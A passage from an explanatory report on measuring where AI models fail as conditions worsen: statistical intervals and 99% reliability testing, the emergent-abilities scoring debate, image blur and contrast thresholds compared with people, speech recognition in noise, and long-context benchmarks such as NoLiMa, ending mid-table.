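A standard large-sample approximation to this procedure gives an interval of about 27K to 40K tokens for the logistic curve without lapses. The choice between 33K and 38K therefore matters less than the sampling error. Intervals for AI agents can be far wider. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

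The bootstrap should resample the probes in the same way the tester collected them. Suppose the 100 questions at each length come from 20 documents with five questions each. Because answers about the same document are related, the tester should draw whole documents, each with all its questions. If those answers have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 questions contain about as much information as 45 independent ones (100 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.3), and the interval at 64K widens to about 55% to 81%. Drawing the questions separately would make the interval too narrow. Similarly, if the tester pads the same question to all six lengths, the tester should keep its six answers together.

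METR's data contain strong dependence of this kind. Each system attempted many of the tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if all the attempts were independent, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of these groups. The actual figure was 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one. METR's 228 tasks also fall into 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used the families, rather than the tasks, as the units for their intervals, and kept each family together when they held out tasks to test their predictions.

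Missing answers also need a scoring rule. In Yang and Wang's main test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams, accepted 2 and returned no answer for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Counting the missing answers as failures gives a rejection rate of 15%. Leaving them out gives 60%, but from only five designs. A user whose software needs an answer would prefer the 15% figure, while a researcher studying the model's judgment would want the missing answers reported separately.

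### From 50% to 99%

A modest number of probes can locate a 50% threshold because the curve is usually steep there, but that threshold is a poor guide to where a model is safe to rely on. Model A's fitted 50% threshold is 110K tokens, more than three times its threshold for 85 right answers. METR likewise notes that a time horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, and that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

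Reading the 99% point from the same fitted curve doesn't work, because the result depends almost entirely on what we assume about lapses. Without lapses, Model A's curve reaches 99% at about 4.5K tokens. With 2% lapses, it doesn't reach 99% at any length. We can't distinguish the two curves from the scores.

A tester who needs 99% has to measure it directly. If the true success rate were only 99%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

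0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

After 300 probes with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%. A perfect score on 100 probes supports a rate of only 97% or more. Establishing 99% at each of Model A's six lengths would take 1,800 probes, all answered correctly.

Good models will often fail this test. A model with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of answering 300 probes without an error. The tester can allow one failure, but then needs 473 probes for the same confidence.

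METR also says that about 300 tasks are needed for each range of task lengths, and stresses that they must be highly diverse. Three hundred questions about 30 contracts may be little better than 30 independent probes, and a perfect score on 30 probes supports a claim of only about 90% reliability. The test must also have almost no broken tasks or wrong answer keys, because if 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model could not score 99%.

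### Is a cliff real?

A sharp drop can come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to list 20 deadlines from a contract and gets credit only if all 20 are right. If its errors are independent and it gets each deadline right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each deadline right | 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all 20 right | 82% | 54% | 29% | 12% |

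As the contract gets longer, accuracy on single deadlines might slip by nine points while the share of perfect lists collapses by 70.

This argument became well known through a dispute about model size. In 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities" that seemed to be missing from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition until it had 13 billion parameters, then suddenly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps came from the choice of how to score the models.

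"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. Small test sets had made the jumps look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With more questions, even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance.

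Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under only two scores, both of which give full credit or none. Schaeffer's team also produced jumps deliberately by giving image networks credit only if they classified several images in a row correctly. Under that rule, networks that improved smoothly with size seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

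A pass mark can have the same effect even without a chain of steps. In *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM), Schaeffer gives the example of 100 basketball players who each take 100 shots. If nearly all make just under 90, only one may meet a 90% standard, and one more basket each could multiply the number who pass.

The paper doesn't claim that sudden changes never happen, and later work has found some that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tracked their performance against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four tests of examination questions and mathematics, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two examination tests, the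 turning point remained when Du and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. Performance climbed gradually after that point, so the results are good evidence that improvement begins at a threshold, but not that it happens in a sudden jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for real jumps. The team trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested whether each could add numbers longer than any it had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between, even when error was measured on a continuous scale. But the share of successful models usually rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a jump even if the odds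 of success had improved only a little.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a 500-million-parameter language model after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times. These are small or partly retrained models, so it isn't clear how often this happens in the largest ones. Broader surveys have mostly found gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition.

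Most of this evidence concerns changes in a model's size or training, while a map of one finished model varies the input, but the arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring is the same in both cases. A tester can rescore the same outputs with partial credit and see whether the cliff remains. Even if the cliff disappears, the all-or-nothing result still matters to someone who needs all 20 deadlines. Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, similarly replied to the mirage argument that only the right answer matters in arithmetic problems. Partial credit is more useful for early warning, because a drop from 99% to 97% on single deadlines shows that complete lists are about to become unreliable.

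Averaging can also hide sharp drop-offs. If a model reliably answers each question up to some length and always fails beyond it, but that length varies by question, the average over all questions will fall gradually. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail, which suggests that something like this happens with agent tasks.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a claim of a sudden change is stronger if it survives not only a different score but also a different prompt and a different selection of test items, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Yang and Wang's results show why the prompt matters. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% beyond collapse when it had to give a full engineering answer, but rejected all ten when asked only whether the beam could carry the load. With the narrower question,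 it also raised no false alarms on beams just inside the limit.

Fable 5.1's results depended on which beams were tested. On the beams where its step appeared, it had rejected every design that was 0.1% beyond the limit. On the main set, it accepted four of eight designs that were 0.3% or 1% beyond the limit, and one of 12 that were at least 3% beyond. Yang and Wang therefore don't treat the step as a general threshold for the model.

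## Where do vision and speech models fail as the signal weakens?

Images and recordings are well suited to measuring thresholds because a program can blur a photograph or add noise to speech in exact amounts. People can take the same tests to provide a human baseline.

### Starting from the view a network recognises best

*PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) presented one of the earliest complete frameworks for testing image networks this way. Sünderhauf and colleagues later recommended the same procedure for robot vision. It starts with the network's preferred view of each kind of object, the image that the network labels correctly with the highest score. The tester then alters that image in steps and gives the network a forced choice at each one.

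RichardWebster and colleagues looked for preferred views among the photographs in the ImageNet training set, which has 1,000 kinds of object, and among renderings of 40 three-dimensional objects, each at 100,000 random angles and sizes. They then made 200 altered versions of each preferred view, with smaller steps between the early versions. The photographs alone produced about nine million test images.

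The forced choice took two forms. In the harder one, the network had to pick the right label from 1,000. In the easier one, the software compared the network's internal response to the altered image with its responses to two unaltered images, one of the same object and one of a different object. The answer counted as right if the response to the altered image was more similar to the response to the matching image.

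Starting from the preferred view makes a decline likely because accuracy begins at or near 100% and has little or no room to rise. If the test started from an arbitrary photograph, accuracy could rise before it fell, for example if the photograph was dark and the tester brightened it. Even from the preferred view, accuracy can recover after falling, for instance if a chair is harder to recognise on its side than upside down. Starting there also makes the threshold optimistic, since a robot will seldom see an object from the angle its network handles best.

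The tests covered five networks from the early years of deep learning, including AlexNet and VGG-19. On the two-choice task, accuracy held up well when objects turned or when contrast and sharpness changed, but most other alterations pushed it below 80%. When an object shrank to a fifth of its original size, every network scored about 60% or less, where guessing would give 50%, even though the object's structure was still clearly visible. On the 1,000-choice task, accuracy fell below 20% at some angles. Raising the contrast quickly reduced accuracy, while lowering it had little effect until the object was very faint.

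All five networks had learned from the same images and followed similar curves, so RichardWebster and colleagues inferred that training data matters more than a network's design. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment didn't vary the training data.

The study collected much less data from people. Twenty-four people did five trials per alteration, all at one level, so there are no human thresholds. On the harder task, people chose among three labels while the networks chose among 1,000. People usually did better, as expected with fewer choices, so the exceptions are more informative. On low-contrast images, people did worse than the networks.

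### Blur and noise since 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) made a much fairer comparison. People and networks both sorted images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle, so chance was 6.25% for both. The networks normally choose among 1,000 labels, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the labels in each category. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise meant to stop the brain from processing the image further, because the networks process an image in a single pass.

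The twelve experiments tested three networks and collected 82,880 answers from people, usually with five or six participants per experiment. People and networks did about equally well when the colours changed. People had a small advantage on low-contrast images and a larger one on images with blur, rotation or random noise. The low-contrast result conflicts with *PsyPhy*, but it deserves more weight because it covers eight contrast levels, with far more than five trials per person.

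As the images got worse, the networks also concentrated their answers on a few categories. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy image "bottle", while people kept using all 16 categories. A network that always answers "bottle" gets every bottle right and everything else wrong, so its average accuracy across the categories is 6.25%, the same as chance. The average curve would therefore level off at chance even though no single category had a success rate near it.

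Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on damaged images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the kind of damage it had trained on, but often failed on other kinds. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored near chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount, though the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A threshold measured on one kind of noise may therefore be of very little use in predicting the threshold for another.

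Within three years, larger models had overtaken people on many kinds of altered images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of these images. The best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the sets. People were still more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

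Training on more images helped more than a better model design did, and this time the researchers had varied both. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on up to 940 million. More data may help partly because a huge collection already includes images with similar damage, and the 2018 experiments had shown how much that matters. According to the 2021 paper, CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text, probably hadn't seen many of the exact distortions but had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

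*LAION-C* (2025) tests models on image distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web-scale data. People beat most models on images broken into mosaics or disrupted by digital glitches, but the best models matched or slightly outperformed people. When part of the image was covered or the brightness changed, models were usually more accurate than people. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), however, describes altered words and characters that people read easily but that vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, fail to read.

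The best evidence on blur for current models comes from *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026), which gave the 2021 blur test to 14 vision-language models. Each model named the object in 160 greyscale photographs at each of eight blur levels. Chen added up each model's drop in accuracy over all levels and divided the total by that of four people. A ratio of 1 means that blur reduced the model's accuracy as much as people's. For seven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the ratio was close enough to 1 to count as equal, with a 90% confidence interval between 0.80 and 1.25.

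Chen also measured the blur at which accuracy falls halfway to chance, which is 6.25%. For a model that gets 98% of clear photographs right, the halfway point is about 52%. Four models, including Gemini and Opus, matched people's blur threshold, and no model exceeded it. At a blur equivalent to 20/165 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what a typical person sees at 165, people got 59% right and Gemini got 61%. At 20/940, people were at chance.

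No model beats people on blurred photographs, so blur may remove information that anyone would need. But the human scores come from only four people, who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, and people with more time might do better. Chen's result therefore shows that the best models match people who get one quick look.

Testing how blur affects a model requires blurring the image itself. When Chen instead showed models the clear photograph and told them to answer as someone with 20/940 vision would, they still got 84 to 98% right. The three leading models could estimate how badly such a person would do, but they didn't change their own answers.

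### Do people and models miss the same photographs?

Two curves can coincide even if the errors fall on different images. A common measure of overlap is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and the expected value assumes that their errors are unrelated. If two people each get 60% right, they should agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, by chance. A κ of 0.40 means that they actually agree on about 71%.

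On the blur test, Chen found a κ of 0.40 between two people and at most 0.35 between a model and people. In the example, that would be 71 shared outcomes out of 100 for two people and at most 69 for a model and a person. The 2021 study found that on blurred images, more accurate models made more human-like errors. But on the twelve sets where models did better than people, Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap that didn't shrink as models improved. A person checking a model's work can catch more of its mistakes when the two miss different images.

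### Eye charts and image size

An eye chart should measure a model's visual acuity directly. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on charts of the letter E turned in different directions. Each chart has 61 letters in eleven rows of decreasing size, and the model reports which way every letter points. In the models' default mode, accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT.

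Claude's errors depended on which way the letter E pointed. On a chart where every E pointed up, it got none right in its default mode and usually answered "down". On a chart where every E pointed down, it got them all right. Its overall score of 76.3% therefore doesn't mean the letters were near the limit of what it could make out.

Wasif and colleagues pooled their results across letter sizes, so they have no acuity threshold, and their charts probably couldn't have produced one. Four of the six E charts used a single direction. On these, the models gave all 61 letters the same answer in 96 to 100% of default-mode trials. A model could do this by reading one large letter and repeating the answer. That wouldn't work on the two charts with mixed directions, yet Claude got 98.7% right and GPT 96.3%, so even the smallest letters must have been mostly legible. To find the limit, a tester would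 need smaller letters, shown one at a time in random directions.

A model's accuracy may also depend on whether people use it through an app or an API. With the same charts and the more detailed of two prompts, Claude scored 98.6% through the API and 71.7% in the consumer app. Nearly all of the gap came from the upward-pointing chart. The app may process uploaded images differently, but the researchers didn't record exact model versions at every session, so the app and the API may also have used different versions.

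Shrinking whole images gives a clearer curve. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports the accuracy of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, as image resolution falls:

| Resolution | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 66.6–68.0 | 66.6–68.0 | 66.6–68.0 | 66.6 | 56.5 | 33.4 |
| 3B model | 59.0 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 25.2 |

The 7B model can work with noticeably smaller images than the 3B model if the criterion is 85% of each model's full-resolution score. Interpolation on a log scale puts that threshold at about 29% resolution for the 3B model and between 20 and 22% for the 7B model. The paper concludes instead that the larger model is more accurate overall but about equally sensitive to resolution, and both curves do have the same shape, with a flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

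A model may also fail to use detail that it receives. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) defines perceptual resolution as the finest visual detail that a vision-language model can express in words. The part of the model that processes the image often retains more detail than the answer reflects. The agent in Psychlab's eye test had a similar weakness, since a person did better with the same pixels.

Models can also respond to differences that people overlook. In one item from *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose at random among four roses that were identical except for a 1% blur on the edge of one. People don't notice such a blur unless they compare the roses carefully. The model chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and all 50 in Chinese, while random choice would give about 12 or 13 in each language.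 This single item is weak evidence, because the blurred rose was third and a preference for the third position would produce the same counts.

### Contrast sensitivity

A person's ability to see a faint pattern depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. They find the lowest visible contrast at each fineness and define sensitivity as 1 divided by that contrast. The curve of sensitivity against fineness separates the patterns a person can see from those they can't, much as an audiogram does for sounds. Human sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

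In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured this boundary in eight open models. They used patches of random noise filtered to a chosen fineness, whereas many human experiments use regular stripes. At each fineness, they tested 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8 and asked in 25 different wordings whether the image contained a pattern. They used ten images for each combination of contrast and wording, which gave 40,000 yes/no answers per model at every fineness. They then fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers and took the contrast where the curve reached 50% as the threshold.

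None of the models matched the human curve in both shape and height. Their correlation with it, which reflects only shape, ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL had the highest correlation, but its average distance from the curve, 131.6 units of sensitivity, was tied for the largest. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest distance, 109.8, but a correlation of only 0.54. The models fell short of human sensitivity mostly on coarse patterns.

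The spacing of the contrast levels limits how precisely the test can measure high sensitivity. The levels are about 0.005 apart, so a threshold at the lowest level above zero would mean a sensitivity of about 200, and one at the next level about 100. Levels spaced by a constant ratio would have avoided this gap.

Rewording the prompt changed many answers, especially for the InternVL2.5 models, while LLaVA-1.5 was steadier. The reported measure is disagreement among answers, which doesn't show how far the threshold moved. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with vision, because one prompt asks about "a pattern" and another about "a noise". A model that detects random noise could reasonably answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

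A willingness to say "yes" could also pass for good eyesight. The zero-contrast images are blank, so the data needed to measure false alarms exist, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate. Its fitted curve also starts at exactly zero, which assumes that a model never sees a pattern in a blank image. Suppose a model says "yes" to 30% of blank images. Its rate of "yes" answers reaches 50% when

0.3 + 0.7F = 0.5,

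which gives F = 0.29, so the model detects only 29% of the patterns at its supposed threshold. A forced choice between a blank image and a patterned one would avoid the problem.

Some evidence still suggests that the curves reflect the models' vision. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested two InternVL3 models on ordinary photographs, removing detail or adding noise at one level of fineness at a time while keeping the total change to the pixels constant. Recognition suffered most at the level where the measured sensitivity was highest. A bias toward "yes" that was equal at every level would not produce that pattern.

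### Speech in noise

In speech tests, the condition axis is usually the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −10 decibels the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The speech reception threshold is the ratio at which a listener recognises half of the words.

The QuickSIN test, a clinical version, takes about a minute. As Interacoustics describes it, the test plays six sentences, each with five key words, over the babble of four other talkers. The signal-to-noise ratio starts at 25 decibels and drops by 5 with each sentence until it reaches 0. If a listener repeats three of the five key words at 5 decibels and none at 0, interpolation puts the threshold at about 4.2 decibels. This estimate is rough because each level tests only five words.

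The threshold also depends on who is talking and how carefully they speak. In *Syllable-rate-adjusted-modulation (SRAM) predicts clear and conversational speech intelligibility*, listeners had a threshold of −9.1 decibels for a woman speaking carefully, at which the noise has about eight times the power of the speech. When she spoke conversationally, the threshold rose to −5.2 decibels. For a male talker, the thresholds were −8.5 and −6.3 decibels. A recogniser tested on careful speech could therefore seem 2 to 4 decibels better than people tested on conversational speech, even if it would do no better than them on the same speech.

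Studies comparing people with speech recognisers disagree, though most now put them fairly close. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern systems as ranging from normal to mildly impaired by the standards of human listeners. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared British listeners with two systems, wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. According to the headline of the press release, machines are now on par with people in noise. However, *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that people got 80% of key words right at 0 decibels, while a recogniser had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. Its human figures come from nine volunteers and earlier studies, so it is weak evidence for a large gap.

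A study may not test enough noise to reach the threshold. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), 20 people transcribed speech at −2.5 to 10 decibels, all easier than the thresholds in the study of careful and conversational speech. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, which used Arabic speech, sighted people with normal hearing went from 95% correct at +10 decibels to 60% at −10, so their threshold lies below the tested range. At −10, blind listeners still got 85% right, while people with hearing loss fell to 25%, so the human baseline at that level depends on who is tested.

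The Arabic study gives the recognisers' errors by type:

| Errors | Words left out | Words replaced | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted listeners, normal hearing | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 16% | 17% |

People left words out more often, while both recognisers added about three times as many words that nobody had said. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, AlphaGalileo's press release on Patman and Chodroff's study, describes a similar contrast in English. Listeners tended to write down fragments of what they had heard, and wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper usually wrote complete, grammatical sentences but was more likely to fill the gaps with wrong information.

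The speech reception threshold is based only on the words a listener gets right, so it doesn't penalise added ones. A listener and a recogniser could both have a threshold of −5 decibels, even if the listener left gaps where the recogniser invented words. Someone who relies on the transcript of a noisy meeting would need to know how often the recogniser adds words at each noise level, because they can't spot invented words in a fluent sentence.

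## Where do language models fail as the input gets longer?

A language model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and the RULER results showed that many models can't use all of it. RULER based each model's effective context length on an average over 13 tasks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) defines it separately for each task, so one model can have several effective lengths.

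The input length a model accepts also depends on the memory available to run it. Verma's first attempt to run Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a 32K-token limit failed because the software couldn't reserve enough memory and estimated that only about 12,200 tokens would fit. The model ran after Verma lowered the limit to 30K and gave it a larger share of the machine's memory. Users will notice this kind of failure because the model doesn't run, but they may not notice when a model accepts a document and uses it badly, because the answer can look normal.

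### Finding one planted sentence

The needle-in-a-haystack test is easy to pass. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence giving the secret code of the river among random numbers, random words or copies of one unrelated sentence, then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, answered correctly at least 96% of the time at 32K tokens.

The question repeats the wording of the hidden sentence, so the model can find it by matching words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the sentence is easier to retrieve because it usually has nothing to do with the surrounding text, and that the answer depends on very little of the document. By contrast, someone who asks whether a tenant can leave early may need a clause headed "Termination" and perhaps two other clauses that modify it.

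### NoLiMa

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the sentence states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Some questions need a further step, such as knowing that Dresden is in the state of Saxony. Combining 58 question-sentence pairs, five background texts and 26 positions gave 7,540 probes at each length.

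The 13 models tested all accept at least 128K tokens. The reference baseline is each model's own score on inputs of up to 1K tokens, and the criterion is 85% of that score. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Accepted length | Short-input score | 85% mark | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128K | 99.3 | 84.4 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 8K |
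| Llama 3.3 70B | 128K | 97.3 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 2K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2M | 92.6 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 2K |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200K | 87.6 | 74.4 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 4K |

At 32K tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of their short-input score. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed RULER at every length up to 128K, but its effective length on this test is only 2K. The two tests use different pass criteria, but that doesn't explain the gap, because at 4K the model also scores well below RULER's fixed threshold of 85.6%.

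The relative criterion is again easier to meet for a model with a low starting score. At 4K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes and Llama 3.3 70B fails, even though Llama scores higher.

Modarressi and colleagues also asked the question directly, naming the opera house. Llama 3.3 70B then answered almost perfectly, even at 32K tokens. The length of the text made little difference when the question contained a phrase the model could match.

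### Recall, state tracking and pattern learning

Newer models are much better at finding facts in long inputs, so researchers have moved on to tasks where the answer isn't written in the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 models on three abilities. Recall means finding a stated fact. State tracking means working out a result by applying a series of changes. One state-tracking task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The model reads a long list of swaps and reports where the balls on one table ended up. Pattern learning means inferring habits from examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

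As inputs grew from 8K to 128K tokens, recall stayed fairly level and state tracking declined steadily. Pattern learning sometimes improved at moderate lengths before it declined. In the worst cases, models lost 80% of the score they had at 8K.

The decline in pattern learning is more surprising, because a longer input contains more examples, which should make the task easier. The decline in state tracking is harder to interpret, because a longer list also contains more swaps. Suppose a model follows each relevant swap correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from an error. It will be right about 90% of the time after 10 such swaps and 37% of the time after 100. Accuracy would therefore fall with length even if the model handled each swap in a long text as well as in a short one.

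Verma kept the size of the task constant. Qwen3-8B had to find four planted strings, identify the most common words, or follow a variable through six updates spread across the text. Two larger models also did the variable-tracking task.

| Correct out of 30 | 2K | 16K | 28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, planted strings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B, common words | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, six steps | 30 | 9 | 10 |
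| Qwen3-14B, six steps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, six steps | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The chain has six steps at every length, so the 8B model's collapse is better evidence of an effect of length than the cup game is. With a criterion of 85%, its threshold for six-step tracking is between 2K and 16K. For the two larger models, the data show only that the threshold is above 28K. Verma recommends reporting such results as a bracket or an "at least", not as a figure such as 10K that nobody measured. The 8B model's bracket is wide partly because Verma left out the 8K result, for which two records disagreed.

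A perfect score on 30 probes is enough to support an 85% criterion but not a much stricter one. The table also doesn't establish a general rule about model size. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model only slightly larger than Qwen3-8B, got all 30 probes right at every length, although Verma ran it on a different version of the software.

### Half a million tokens and beyond

Yen and colleagues also tested several commercial models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 512K tokens. The models' recall was close to perfect, but on the cup game and two similar tasks they often did no better than a simple strategy such as guessing a cup at random, and sometimes did worse. The researchers instructed the models not to rely on code, so the result concerns what they can do by reading. The cup game would be much easier for a model that could run a short program.

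*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the adaptive test of the same name, covered more lengths. It tested 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them at lengths up to a million tokens. For each of those seven, it averaged the height of the response curve up to 128K tokens and again up to 1M.

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 on retrieval up to 128K tokens and 49.7 up to 1M, which implies an average of about 45 between those two lengths. The retrieval test hides eight similar items in a long conversation, so it is much harder than finding one odd sentence. The same model still averaged 98.3 up to 1M on classifying new items from labelled examples in the prompt. In the overall ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro led up to 128K and Claude Opus 4.6 led up to 1M. Extending the range to 1M lowered Opus's overall score by 8.5% and the average model's by 24.3%.

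These averages use a linear length axis, so lengths above 512K make up half of the 1M figure. The testing program cut the middle out of inputs that didn't fit a model's context window, so some low scores at 1M partly reflect the model's input limit.

### What causes the decline?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models fail on longer inputs: the inputs contain more distractions, models neglect text in certain positions, training includes too few long texts, and long tasks require combining more facts. In ordinary documents, these factors all change together with length, as they did in the natural-length study of Qwen2.5-7B.

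*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of length. The experimenters hid all the filler from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, but kept the relevant text spaced as if up to 30K tokens of filler lay in between. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9%.

Liu repeated the procedure and added a control in which the same filler stayed visible. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the river's code 96 to 99% of the time with the filler visible, but only 48 to 54% of the time with it hidden. Hiding the filler lowered accuracy, probably because the model's training never includes such long gaps. This seriously weakens the case that length alone hurts retrieval, but it doesn't settle whether length alone hurts reasoning. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text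 filling the input to about 4K tokens, and 36.0% with blank space instead.

#### Distraction

Liu attributes the errors to competing statements in the input. When the filler was made up of statements in the same format as the hidden one, accuracy at 8K to 32K tokens fell to between 11 and 21%. Nearly all of the loss came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Across the five models tested, accuracy on inputs of up to 2K tokens was 97 to 100% with no such statements and 25 to 52% with at least one.

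But a text that gives the river two codes in identical sentences has no single right answer. Even a careful reader could only guess, and with three rivals would be right a quarter of the time. The texts at 32K tokens contained about 50 rivals on average, so the low scores partly reflect contradictions in the documents. The finding that statements about *other* objects lowered scores very little is sounder, but Liu could establish it only for short inputs, since every text of 4K tokens or more contained a rival.

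In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) give models a list of random "words", about 128K tokens long, and ask them to find the only run of five in alphabetical order. To make the task harder, they add eight decoy runs, each with one pair out of order, or use shorter words so that more fit into the same number of tokens. Models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks but much worse as the difficulty rose.

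The wording of the request also affected accuracy. In a related task, Jain and Velingker asked for every matching run instead of one, although each list still contained only one. Most models became less accurate, but Opus improved considerably. Length can't explain the differences in any of these comparisons, because the input length hardly changes. A claim that a model works at 128K tokens therefore isn't very informative unless the tester also describes what those tokens contain.

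#### Position and training

Verma discovered the effect of position by accident. In an early version of the retrieval test, Qwen3-8B found all the planted strings 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight, although eight should have been harder. The program had placed more of the eight near the end of the text, where the model found them more easily. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions, and the model then found all four strings every time.

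Modarressi and colleagues checked whether the hidden sentence's position could account for NoLiMa's results. They placed the sentence at the same distances from the end of texts of different lengths. Position explained much of the difference in scores on one-step questions. It wasn't the only cause, because scores on two-step questions fell as the text grew, even when the sentence was equally close to the question.

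A change to how a model represents position gives more direct evidence, because the text and the trained weights stay the same. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several such changes on NoLiMa. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
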